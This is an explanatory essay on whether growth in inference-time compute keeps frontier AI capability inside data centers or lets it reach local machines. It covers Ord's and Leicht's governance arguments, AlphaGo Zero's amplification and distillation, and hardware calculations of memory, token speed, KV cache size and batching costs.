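# Whether inference-time compute scaling keeps frontier AI capability inside data centers

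## The question and the terms it needs

Anyone with an internet connection can download a good language model, but the best results depend more and more on how much computation goes into running the model on each task. A hard task can take millions of tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes, each roughly a short word or part of one. People who download a model may not own a machine that can produce that many tokens in a useful time, in which case the strongest capability stays in data centers. Or models may shrink, and the price of tokens fall, fast enough that the capability reaches ordinary computers after a delay. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argued that rapid growth in this computation would make downloadable models somewhat less important.

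Two software projects from 2026 give a sense of scale. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini describes using 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to write a compiler from scratch. Over two weeks, they used 2 billion input tokens and 140 million output tokens, at a cost of just under $20,000. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes a larger project, in which up to 64 copies of Claude at a time translated Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original code was 535,496 lines long, and the translation took 11 days. The developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its usage as 5.9 billion tokens of fresh input, 690 million of output and 72 billion of input re-read from a cache, or about $165,000 at list prices. Carlini and Sumner were Anthropic employees writing about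 an Anthropic product, and neither task was typical, because both had unusually thorough tests to guide the work.

### Training and inference

Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Ord splits training into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines it with feedback. The model is then deployed for people to use. Inference is running a trained model, and inference-time compute, which many papers call test-time compute, is the computation this takes. The developer pays for training once, but someone, not necessarily the developer, pays for inference on every task. Training can also involve inference, because developers run models to generate training material. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained its o3 model partly on the output of its predecessor, o1.

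The history of the present question starts with o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), published on September 12 of that year, introduced it as a model that writes a long chain of thought, a running text of intermediate steps, before it answers. The usual name for such a system is a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained o1 to do this by reinforcement learning, which rewards the attempts that turn out well. One chart in the announcement plotted accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, against inference-time compute. Accuracy rose steadily along a logarithmic axis, which means roughly

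accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(C)

where C is the compute and b is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase buys. Twice that gain takes a hundred times the compute, and three times the gain takes a thousand times.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) concludes that a straight line on such a chart means costs rise exponentially for constant progress. It also notes that OpenAI printed no numbers on the compute axis, so outsiders could not work out b. The line cannot stay straight forever because no score can exceed 100%; on similar charts for brute-force sampling, the straight stretch typically runs from about 20% to 80%. The extra tokens also took time. ARC Prize, which runs a benchmark of puzzles, needed 70 hours to test o1 on 400 of them, compared with 30 minutes for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model.

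### Three ways to spend more

A user or developer can buy more inference in three ways, and they load a machine differently.

The first way to use more inference-time compute is to have the model write a longer chain of thought. With one answer per problem, o1 averaged 74% on the 2024 AIME, where GPT-4o averaged 12%, though some of that gap comes from o1's extra training. The second is to make many attempts in parallel. OpenAI got 83% by taking a vote among 64 of o1's answers to each problem, and 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a learned scoring function. The third is to run an agent for longer, as in Carlini's two-week compiler project. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, so that one task can take many steps.

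Researchers also classify inference-time scaling in other ways. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) distinguishes parallel attempts, sequential revision of an answer, and "internal" scaling, in which the model varies the length of its reasoning with the difficulty of the task. A long agent run can include all three.

Parallel attempts help little without a verifier, a test or model that selects the correct answer from several. For example, OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, with a version of o1 that had further training in programming. The rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. Choosing the 50 from a large pool using tests and a scoring function earned 213 points, while choosing them at random would have earned about 156. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions, the model scored 362, above the gold-medal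 threshold, without any selection beforehand, because the contest's own grader in effect served as the verifier.

Agent runs are expensive partly because the model has to take account of the task's whole history at each new step, at least in the setup studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The study ran eight models on 500 real software bugs and found that a task took about 1,200 times the tokens of a multi-turn chat about code, and 3,500 times those of a single-turn reasoning problem. Most of these tokens were input. To avoid processing the same text again at every step, the machine keeps a KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that the model uses to generate text. The cache saves computation but takes up memory, and it grows with the length of the text.

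### Where a model can run

Many of the strongest models run only on servers that their developer owns or has contracted for. Customers send text and get text back, but the model's parameters never leave those servers. Customers may not even see everything the model writes. OpenAI showed o1's users a summary of the chain of thought and hid the original, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

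Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, whether or not it fits on a machine they own. Those who lack the machine can rent data-center chips. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did much of their testing this way in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, reaching four lower-priced models through Amazon's cloud service. Because of renting, a model can run in a data center without being under its developer's control, though people often conflate the two. Heavy inference could therefore keep a capability inside data centers and still leave it available to anyone who can pay for the chips.

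The third place is local hardware, a machine that an individual or small office can buy and run on site.

Where a model runs matters for safety because a company that serves it can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts, but cannot do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine. Rules that identify dangerous models by training compute have a related weakness. Caparelli Piochi argues in *The Inference Gap* (2026) that a model below the threshold can match frontier capability if its user gives it enough inference compute.

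Data centers have a speed advantage beyond better chips. To produce a token, a chip has to read the parameters it needs from memory, so the speed one user gets usually depends on memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second. A busy server uses batching, which means it handles many streams of tokens at once and each reading of the parameters serves all of them. A person at home with one conversation open uses each reading for a single stream.

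Local hardware comes in three tiers by memory: a gaming graphics card with up to 32 GB, a laptop or desktop with 128 GB, and a workstation with several hundred GB. Three techniques help a model run within those limits.

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the model needs less memory. According to Engadget's *What hardware does your PC need to run a local AI model?*, most people who run models at home use versions with about four bits per parameter, roughly a quarter of the original size.

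Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires the stronger model's text, not its parameters, so developers have one reason to hide chains of thought.

A mixture-of-experts model uses only a fraction of its parameters, called the active parameters, for each token, but the machine running it must store all its parameters. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is fast because it uses only 3.6 billion parameters per token, but the machine must still store all 21 billion.

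At four bits each, a billion parameters take up half a gigabyte, though real files are somewhat larger. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B needs 17 to 20 GB, according to Engadget, and fits the bottom tier. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B needs 43 GB and fits the middle tier. Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot, takes around 600 GB, which only the largest workstations could hold. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which alone take about 1.4 TB, too much for any of the three tiers. In July 2026 only two models ranked above K3 on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, so an open-weight model can be close to the best in the world and still be too large to run locally.

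### What counts as local reach

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has shown by a given date. Because it keeps moving, "catching up" can be measured in more than one way. The lag is the time between the first frontier model to reach a score and the first open-weight or local model to match it. The fixed-capability cost is the price, at a given date, of reaching a performance level that an earlier model set. These measures can diverge, since last year's best performance may become very cheap while this year's costs more than ever.

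A capability counts as within local reach only if the model fits on the machine, the machine produces the needed tokens in acceptable time, and the extra tokens lead to success.

Whether a model fits in memory depends mostly on its total parameter count, since even a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, must store them all. The KV cache also takes up memory, and parallel attempts need more of it because each keeps a record of its own text.

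Time is the number of tokens divided by the speed. According to Engadget, five to ten tokens a second keeps pace with most people's reading, which is plenty for a chat. At ten a second, the 140 million tokens that Carlini's agents wrote would take 162 days, before counting the 2 billion they read. Over the two weeks of the actual job, the 16 agents together wrote an average of about 116 tokens a second and read about 1,650. The acceptable wait depends on the user. Someone who wants a proof may be content to wait a week, while a programmer waiting on a bug fix will give up much sooner.

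The condition about success is the easiest to overlook, because the o1 chart makes it look as if it is always met. Yang and colleagues gave five cheaper models up to four times their normal token allowance and compared them with Claude Opus 5.5 answering once. On contest programming, four of the five improved when allowed to write two programs and keep the one that passed more of the published examples; GLM-5 went from 66% to 81%. On 30 command-line tasks for agents, the extra allowance did not improve scores. Opus solved 43% of them, the best of the cheaper models solved 10%, and the other four solved none. The three cheaper models that also tried comparing plans or reviewing their own progress did no better than before. Thirty tasks is a small sample, but a model that starts at zero may have little ability for extra tokens to amplify. Bai and colleagues found that when one model attempted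 the same bug four times, accuracy tended to level off beyond the cheaper runs, and the expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a more hopeful result for small models in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They organized copies of Qwen3.8-27B into teams of ten that shared notes, ran several teams side by side, and kept the best result. At equal cost, the teams beat GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, on four of eight tasks. Every task came with an automatic scorer, which much real work lacks. Still, a model of that size fits on a gaming card at four bits, and the extra tokens did lead to success on those four tasks, so the remaining obstacle is time. Winning one of the four, which involved writing a computer-checkable mathematical proof, took eight teams, or 80 agents running for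 12 hours each.

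## Arguments about whether heavy inference favours data centers

Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, published *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* with Forethought in February 2025. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in London, released a revised version that October. Both versions start from reports that AI companies had trained models much larger than GPT-4 and got only modest gains, possibly because they were running out of good training text. Meanwhile, OpenAI had shown with o1 another way to turn computation into performance. Ord asked what would happen if most further growth in computation went into inference.

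His answer depends on when developers use the extra inference. The extra inference favors data centers if developers use it at deployment, to respond to customers' requests, but not if they use it during training, to produce material for the next model.

### Who pays to run the model

Suppose that training levels off at roughly the scale of GPT-4 (GPT-5 in the October version), while the inference spent on each task grows 100-fold. A thief who steals the model's weights (its parameters) avoids the cost of training it. That saving stops growing when training levels off, and it even shrinks over time, since the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by about a factor of four a year, according to figures Forethought takes from the research group Epoch AI. But the thief still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost at the scale at which people use leading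 models.

People who legally download an open-weight model also have to pay for the computation to run it. When developers used nearly all their computation for training, releasing the weights gave users the benefit of that computation. If performance comes from inference instead, users have to supply the computation themselves. Ord called this "bring your own compute" in an interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

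An appendix to both versions puts the costs into a formula. Over a model's lifetime, and ignoring constant factors, the total computation is

C ≈ N·D + C_post + d·N·I

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the pre-training data, C_post is the computation used in post-training, d is the number of tasks people give the model, and I is the number of tokens per task. For a model at GPT-4's level, Ord takes N as 10¹², D as 10¹³ and I as 1,000. Inference then overtakes pre-training once people have given the model 10 billion tasks. If each task takes 100 times as many tokens, the crossover comes at 100 million tasks. With his numbers, inference costs the following multiples of pre-training:

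| Number of tasks | At 1,000 tokens each | At 100,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10 billion | 1 | 100 |

Ord's argument works well for a company that serves the public, which is near the bottom of this table. Someone with a thousand hard tasks is in the top row. Even after the 100-fold increase, that person pays a hundred-thousandth of what it cost to pre-train the model, so free weights are still a very good deal.

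Ord's claims became weaker between the two versions. In February he wrote that rapid growth in inference at deployment would "lower" the importance of open-weight models, which he changed to "somewhat lower" in October. He had also written that open-weight models could become "much less valuable" to their users, and he dropped the "much". In October he added an exception, that inference scaling increases the number of models good enough for someone who wants very good performance on a small number of tasks, such as finding information needed for chemical or biological weapons.

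The premise that training has leveled off is also open to question. Ord told 80,000 Hours that it was "somewhat disputed". His evidence for it included GPT-4.5, which used about ten times the computation of GPT-4, but which OpenAI announced quietly and soon said it would retire. Since then, open-weight models, at least, have kept growing, including Kimi K3. If training does keep scaling, the weights become more valuable, which weakens Ord's argument. But larger models are also harder to fit on a home machine, so data centers may keep their advantage because of memory even if running costs don't give them one.

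### A few tasks or use at scale

In Ord's best-known illustration, a model trained with 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it used 10,000 times as much inference. The European Union's AI Act applies its stricter rules from 10²⁵ FLOP, so they would not cover the smaller model. Ord's numbers roughly follow a rule of thumb in Forethought's version, which counts each tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training. Four tenfold increases in inference would therefore count as 2.8 in pre-training, close to the three in the example.

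Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens. With 10,000 times the inference, it would take 10 million tokens, and a home machine generating ten tokens a second would need about 12 days to produce it. Someone with one important question might accept that wait, but a small firm with fifty questions a day would have to use a data center even if it already had the model's weights. Ord also mentions a factor of 100,000 for a few tasks, at which the same machine would need nearly four months per answer.

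All this assumes the model can make use of so many tokens. Many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more inference doesn't improve results, and Ord thinks a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the usual amount might waste most of it. Developers have been raising the amount of inference that models can use before they reach this plateau. OpenAI showed that o3's score was still rising when it used 10,000 times as much computation as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

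Developers rely partly on training to make models able to use large inference budgets. Ord told 80,000 Hours that models lose coherence each time their chain of thought gets ten times longer, unless the developer puts a lot more reinforcement learning into keeping them on track. The ability to use a large budget is therefore in the weights, which slightly weakens his argument that heavy inference makes weights less valuable. He accepts that the newest weights would still be worth having for this reason.

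Besides the illustration, *The Inference Gap* also gives a real example. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and matched o1's reported performance. So a model well below the European threshold could perform as well as one of the best models of its time. The example is weaker evidence that inference made up for a lack of training, because o1 was also a reasoning model.

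### Does expensive inference stop misuse?

Worries about AI misuse often focus on attackers with little money. Anton Leicht, in *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, written after OpenAI announced o3 but before its release, argues that inference scaling makes misuse harder for them in the short term. An extortionist will use a cheap tool, such as an open-weight model on his own computer, but he generally won't spend heavily on AI infrastructure. If the best output requires a large cluster of chips, he has to buy that output from one of the few companies with such a cluster. Those companies are fairly good at blocking abuse, governments can regulate them, and they have strong commercial reasons not to help criminals.

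Leicht's argument is much better for high-volume crime than for a targeted attack, which is Ord's few-tasks case. A fraudster who sends millions of messages needs each one to be cheap, so a 100-fold rise in the cost of a message could ruin the business. Someone who wants to break into one company's network has a single task, and a gang expecting a large ransom could treat a bill like the one for Carlini's compiler, just under $20,000, as an ordinary expense.

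The few-tasks case also has a weakness. Ord says extra inference helps most when the answer can be checked objectively. An intruder finds out quickly whether an attack on a computer system has worked, so he can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that succeeds. But for chemical and biological weapons, which are Ord's own example, a computer usually can't confirm that a procedure would work in a laboratory. For that kind of task, a huge inference budget may produce many plausible answers and no way to choose among them.

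Leicht's argument also depends on the cluster's owner policing what the model does. This condition holds when the best model is available only through its developer, but an attacker who rents chips and runs an open-weight model on them doesn't have to get past the developer's safeguards.

Leicht expects the relief to be temporary, because costs will fall far enough for people to run dangerous models outside the big clusters. He worries about the laws that governments pass in the meantime. Legislators might give open-source models broad exemptions because misuse looks expensive this year, and then fail to revise the law when misuse becomes cheap. Or they might start monitoring the clusters, which would work reasonably well for a while, and be reluctant to stop afterwards.

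### When the inference goes into training

Ord's conclusion about weights reverses if developers use the inference during training. They then run that inference only once, the improvement is stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights benefits without much computation of their own.

In the simplest version, a developer runs a reasoning model at great length on mathematics and programming problems, keeps the solutions that pass a check, and trains the next model on them. In a more ambitious version, the developer amplifies a model by giving it far more inference than usual, then distills the result by training a model to produce the same answers directly. The distilled model is a better starting point for the next round of amplification and distillation. Distillation usually produces a smaller model, but here it need not, because the saving comes from skipping the extra inference.

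The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it began with random play and learned only from games against itself. Given a position, its neural network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win.

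Amplification consists of a search. Before each move in training, the program ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, using the network to decide which moves to explore and how good the resulting positions were. This took about 0.4 seconds. The search produced a new set of move probabilities, π, which usually favored much stronger moves than the network had chosen by itself. The program played games using π and recorded the winner, z. For distillation, it then adjusted the network's parameters, θ, to reduce

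l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is small when the network predicted the winner correctly, and the second is small when its move probabilities match those from the search. The last term penalizes large parameters so that the network doesn't fit its training games too closely. The improved network then guides the next search, making it stronger, and the process repeats. The final version trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Ord calculates that this took about 1,160 rounds, at 25,000 games a round.

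Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. They included the trained network without search, so that it played the move it rated most likely. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. GPUs and TPUs are two kinds of chip for running neural networks.

| Player | Hardware | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
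| AlphaGo Lee, which beat the champion Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | (not given) | 3,055 |

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which had searched using 176 GPUs. Training had built most of the strength that once required that hardware into the network's weights, so it could choose a move after evaluating the board once. Adding search made the same network 2,130 points stronger. If the Elo scale holds over so large a gap, the version without search would win less than one game in 100,000 against the version with it. Distillation can therefore bring the capability of a former frontier system to a modest local machine, but anyone with enough compute to search remains far ahead.

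Language models may not behave this way. Every game of Go has a winner, which gives a clear training signal, but much of what people ask of a language model has no such test. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the full loop of amplification and distillation had less than a 50% chance of working for language models, and perhaps 10%. In October he added that nobody had yet seen a laboratory use the loop successfully on them. A simpler version, with one round of training on a stronger model's reasoning, is far less speculative, and o3 may have been an example.

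### Cheaper for everyone, including the leader

AlphaGo Zero with search was much stronger than AlphaGo Lee and used a twelfth as many TPUs. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of such an improvement. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, including for whoever spends the most.

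They write performance as p = f(i), where i is an actor's spending on computation. Better chips and algorithms raise f(i) over time for every i. In their example, a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual each spend a constant amount. At the start, none can build a model with "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of improvement, the company after two and the individual after three. By then, the large investor has moved well beyond Capability X.

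Pilz and colleagues analyse the cost of training a model, but the same reasoning applies to inference. Suppose that accuracy follows the straight line in OpenAI's o1 chart, accuracy ≈ a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is inference compute, and that a laboratory spends 1,000 times as much per task as a home user running the same model. The laboratory then scores 3b points higher. If efficiency improves tenfold a year for both, the home user reaches the laboratory's present score in three years, but the laboratory gains another 3b points in that time, so the gap is unchanged. On these assumptions, local hardware eventually reaches any given level of capability, but never the best level available at the time.

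The gap can close if performance hits a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a voice-controlled application that only has to recognize a fixed set of commands. Once it does so reliably, a better model adds nothing, and cheaper ones catch up. The gap can also widen, because leading companies have raised their spending much faster than anyone else. In a contest such as financial trading or a lawsuit, a small lead may be worth a great deal even near the ceiling, because the aim is to outperform the opponent.

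Publishing a model's weights lets other people use it without training it themselves, but they still need the computation to run it. How long this remains a barrier depends on how fast running costs fall. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) finds that the record of falling inference prices partly supports the view that the divide between those with and without large amounts of computation is temporary. Ord is more cautious about extrapolating. He told 80,000 Hours that costs will eventually stop falling, and that nobody knows whether this will happen while the strongest systems are still too expensive for most tasks.

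### Rented chips and scattered data centers

Heavy inference can stay in data centers without staying under the developer's control, because people can run open-weight models on rented chips. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of it permanently. Users can then remove the model's safeguards whether they own the hardware or rent it. If they rent, however, the cloud company knows who is paying and can close the account. This kind of rented use matters more as open-weight models get closer to the frontier.

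In the opposite case, a developer keeps a model entirely inside the company. It might use a million times the normal amount of inference compute on a few of its own projects and never sell that level of performance. Ord told 80,000 Hours that this worried him more than rich customers buying better answers. Frontier capability would then be in a data center that outsiders could not use at any price.

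Heavy inference also doesn't need one enormous site. Chips training a model together have to exchange information constantly and very fast, so companies put them in the same place. Inference is easier to spread out, especially when it consists of parallel attempts, which can run separately and send back only their finished answers. A single long chain of thought is harder to divide, since each token depends on the ones before it. Ord concludes that more companies will be able to supply inference, and that rules requiring cloud companies to check their customers' identities, monitoring of data centers, and limits on chip exports will probably become less effective.

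Leicht reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that monitoring becomes easier because top-quality output has to pass through a small number of clusters. He compares heavy inference with a world in which an ordinary computer could run a good model, whereas Ord compares it with training, which very few sites can do. Heavy inference can run at more sites than training can, but at fewer than a model that needs only an ordinary computer. The number of sites grows as people find ways to use smaller or more scattered groups of chips.

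This could affect export controls on China. China's computing sites are fragmented, which has been a disadvantage, but ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* argues that they become more useful as inference grows in importance. A country can still run short of chips if enough people want to use its models, because serving a whole population every day takes far more chips than working on a few important problems for a government. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Lennart Heim, one of Pilz's coauthors, suggested that the real question for export controls might be whether China had enough chips to deploy reasoning models at scale.

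A small number of heavy tasks is also hard to spot. Ord told 80,000 Hours that if one customer of a large service used a million times as much inference as usual, the total would rise only by as much as a million ordinary users add, and someone watching overall computation might not notice. Models may become easier to steal too. If inference allows a smaller model to match a larger one, a thief has less data to copy. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* predicts that theft will become harder to prevent, even as the stolen model becomes more expensive to use.

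Several writers have responded by proposing rules for inference itself. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), the emerging view is that training thresholds still work as a first filter but need to be supplemented with separate rules for inference. *The Inference Gap* proposes that companies declare the largest reasoning budget a customer can set for each request. This works only where the company controls the machines, so for open-weight models the proposal relies on a statement in the documents published with the model. Ord still sees some value in making cloud companies check who their customers are, because these companies own many of the chips. Such checks could catch someone who rents a thousand chips for a weekend, but not someone who runs a home computer on one question for 12 days.

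## Calculations of what a local machine can run

The estimate of 12 days for one very long answer assumed a home machine that generates ten tokens a second. Some machines on sale in 2026 run some models five or even twenty times faster, and others are slower. A machine's memory size and memory bandwidth give a fairly good idea of what it can do with a given model.

### Whether the model fits

The memory a model needs, in bytes, is

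M = N·w/8 + K

where N is the total number of parameters, w is the number of bits that store each one, and K is the size of the KV cache. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes.

At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes 27 × 16 / 8 = 54 GB before any cache, too much for a gaming card. At 4 bits it takes 13.5 GB. Real files are larger. The compressed version of Google's Gemma 3 27B is 17 GB, according to Engadget, which is about five bits per parameter. The usual "4-bit" formats keep some parameters at higher precision and store scaling factors. A 32 GB card would still have about 15 GB free for the cache.

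Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, which take up 2 TB at 16 bits each or 500 GB at 4 bits. In practice, it needs about 600 GB. Fitting it into a 128 GB machine would require storing each parameter in about one bit, with no room left for anything else, and quantization usually reduces accuracy well before that point. Linking machines helps somewhat. NVIDIA claims that two of its DGX Spark desktop computers, with 128 GB each, can run a 405-billion-parameter model at 4 bits when connected by cable. This is consistent with the formula, which gives about 203 GB for such a model.

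### How fast one user gets tokens

A machine deals with a request in two stages, as Willison explains. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which engineers call prefill, and the limit there is how much arithmetic the chip can do. It then writes the answer one token at a time. That takes little arithmetic, so the limit is how fast the machine can read the active parameters and the KV cache for each token:

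tokens per second ≤ B / (A·w/8 + K)

Here B is the bandwidth in bytes per second and A is the number of active parameters. In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, A equals N.

NVIDIA lists the DGX Spark's bandwidth as 273 GB per second. Llama 3.1 8B takes 4.9 GB at 4 bits, and the Spark must read all of it to write each token, so it can write at most 273 / 4.9 = 56 tokens per second. *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance* (2025), from Ollama, a company that makes software for running models locally, reports a measured speed of 38. The last row below comes from another test, LMSYS's *NVIDIA DGX Spark In-Depth Review* (2025). All the prompts were short enough that the cache can be ignored.

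| Model on a DGX Spark | Size of parameters | Calculated limit (tokens/s) | Measured (tokens/s) | Measured as share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit | 4.9 GB | 56 | 38.0 | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 4-bit | 17 GB | 16 | 10.8 | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 4-bit | 43 GB | 6.3 | 4.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 8-bit | 70 GB | 3.9 | 2.7 | 69% |

The measured speeds are all close to 70% of the limit, although the models differ almost ninefold in size and the two groups used different software. No chip reads memory at its full advertised rate for long. For a dense model, a buyer can estimate the speed well by dividing the memory bandwidth by the file size and taking off 30%.

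The formula is less accurate for mixture-of-experts models. With 3.6 billion active parameters at 4 bits, gpt-oss-20b should read 1.8 GB per token and reach about 150 tokens a second on the Spark, but Ollama measured 58. OpenAI left some of the model's layers at 16 bits, so it reads more than 1.8 GB, and fixed delays matter more when reading the weights for each token takes only a few milliseconds. Even so, these models suit machines with a lot of fairly slow memory. OpenAI's larger gpt-oss-120b generated 41 tokens a second on the Spark, about nine times as many as Llama 70B.

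Gaming cards have less memory than the Spark but are much faster. LMSYS got 205 tokens a second from gpt-oss-20b on an RTX 5090, compared with 50 on the Spark. Apple's M3 Ultra chip has a bandwidth of 819 GB per second, three times the Spark's. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits each. If a machine with the M3 Ultra's bandwidth also had 600 GB of memory, it could run the model at up to 819 / 16 = 51 tokens a second. For a model of this kind, getting enough memory is therefore harder than getting enough bandwidth.

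Users can also speed up a model with speculative decoding. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, accepting or rejecting each in a way that leaves the probabilities of its output unchanged. The machine reads the large model's parameters once per pass, however many tokens it accepts. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the average number of tokens per pass as

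V = (1 − α^γ) / (1 − α)

where γ is the number of guesses and α is the chance that the large model accepts each one. With four guesses and an 80% chance, V is about 3. The actual gain is smaller, because the small model also takes time. LMSYS saw speeds up to double on the Spark. In *Measured inference benchmarks on a single DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, one owner reported that a version of Gemma 4 went from 30 to 55 tokens a second. Guessing two tokens ahead worked better than guessing four, since the large model accepted 84% of first guesses but only 27% of fourth ones. Data centers use the same trick, so it doesn't close the gap with them.

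Reading input slows a local machine much less than writing output does. The forum post gives speeds of about 6,000 tokens a second for reading a prompt and about 56 for writing. At those speeds, the 2 billion tokens that Carlini's agents read while writing their compiler would take four days, and the 140 million they wrote would take a month. This assumes that a model small enough to run that fast could write a compiler.

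A data center can also generate tokens faster for a single user by splitting a model over many chips that each read part of it at the same time. Erdil calculates a maximum of 189 tokens a second for Llama 3 70B at 8 bits, using 24 NVIDIA H100 chips and speculative decoding. LMSYS's Spark generated 2.7 tokens a second with a model of the same size, without speculative decoding. Beyond 24 chips, the speed would fall because the chips have to exchange results several times in every layer and the delays add up. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, gives the rule of thumb that a data center's maximum speed for dense models falls with the square root of the number of parameters. On a single machine, speed falls in direct proportion to the number of parameters. A dense model four times larger would run at half the speed in a data center and a quarter of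 the speed on a home machine.

### What a long context adds

For every token in the context, a model stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in each of its layers. The usual size of the cache in bytes is

K = 2 · n_layers · n_heads · d · L · q

where n_heads is the number of key heads in each layer (there are as many value heads), d is how many numbers each head holds, L is the length of the context in tokens, and q is the number of bytes per number. The 2 is there because the machine stores both keys and values.

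A 70-billion-parameter dense model might have 80 layers, with eight key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head. If it stores keys and values at 16 bits, each token of context takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or about 0.33 MB. A context of 100,000 tokens adds 33 GB to the 43 GB of parameters. The 76 GB total still fits in a Spark, but the machine has to read all of it to generate each token, so the speed limit drops from 6.3 tokens a second to 3.6. A reasoning model or agent therefore slows down as its own text gets longer.

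DeepSeek's models shrink the cache by storing a compressed version of the keys and values, which requires more arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6 NVFP4* (2026) lists K2.6 as using the architecture of DeepSeek-V3, which, according to Erdil, stores 512 numbers per layer for each token. Moonshot's model card, *Kimi K2.6*, lists 61 layers and 64 attention heads. If K2.6 also stores 512 numbers per layer, 100,000 tokens take about 6 GB at 16 bits, and its full context of 256,000 tokens takes about 16 GB. Storing separate keys and values for all 64 heads, with 128 numbers each, would take about 200 GB for 100,000 tokens. The compression makes long contexts practical only on a machine that already has room for the 600 GB of parameters.

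### Why data-center tokens are cheap

Batching spreads the cost of reading the parameters over many streams. Erdil puts this into a formula for a dense model on one chip, ignoring the cache:

chip-seconds per token = max( p·N / (b·B), 2·N / C )

The first term is the time spent reading. It equals the size of the parameters (p bytes each) divided by the bandwidth, shared among b streams. The second is the time spent on arithmetic, at two operations per parameter, on a chip that does C operations a second. Batching doesn't reduce the second term. As b rises, the cost of a token falls in proportion until the two terms are equal, at

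b* = p·C / (2·B)

An H100 does about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and reads 3.3 TB a second, so b* is about 300. In this idealized case, the chip can serve up to about 300 people at once as fast as it serves one, and at 300 each token costs a three-hundredth as much.

Erdil's full model also accounts for the cache and the communication between chips. For DeepSeek-V3, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, it gives an efficient arrangement of 54 H100s serving 247 streams at 116 tokens a second each, for $1.10 per million tokens. In the same model, the fastest possible arrangement for a single stream is 14 chips generating 215 tokens a second. Those chips cost $28 an hour and generate 774,000 tokens in that time, or about $36 per million. A user with exclusive use of the hardware would get answers about twice as fast and pay about 33 times as much per token.

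The saving gets smaller as a server fills up. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites a test on NVIDIA's A800 chips in which the cost per token fell by a factor of 2.6 when simultaneous requests rose from 8 to 48. In the paper's own measurements, the cost fell most steeply at even lower loads, like those of a home user.

Long contexts also weaken the advantage of batching, because each stream has its own cache that must be read separately. In the 70-billion-parameter example, one stream with 100,000 tokens of context has to read 76 GB per token. Eight such streams together read the 43 GB of parameters once and eight caches of 33 GB each, which comes to 38 GB per token. Batching eight streams therefore cuts the reading per token only by half, compared with nearly a factor of eight at short contexts. The same applies in data centers, so long agent runs on models with large caches gain less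 from batching than ordinary chats do.

### Running parallel attempts at home

A home user can also use batching by running 30 attempts at the same problem, or 30 separate problems, side by side.

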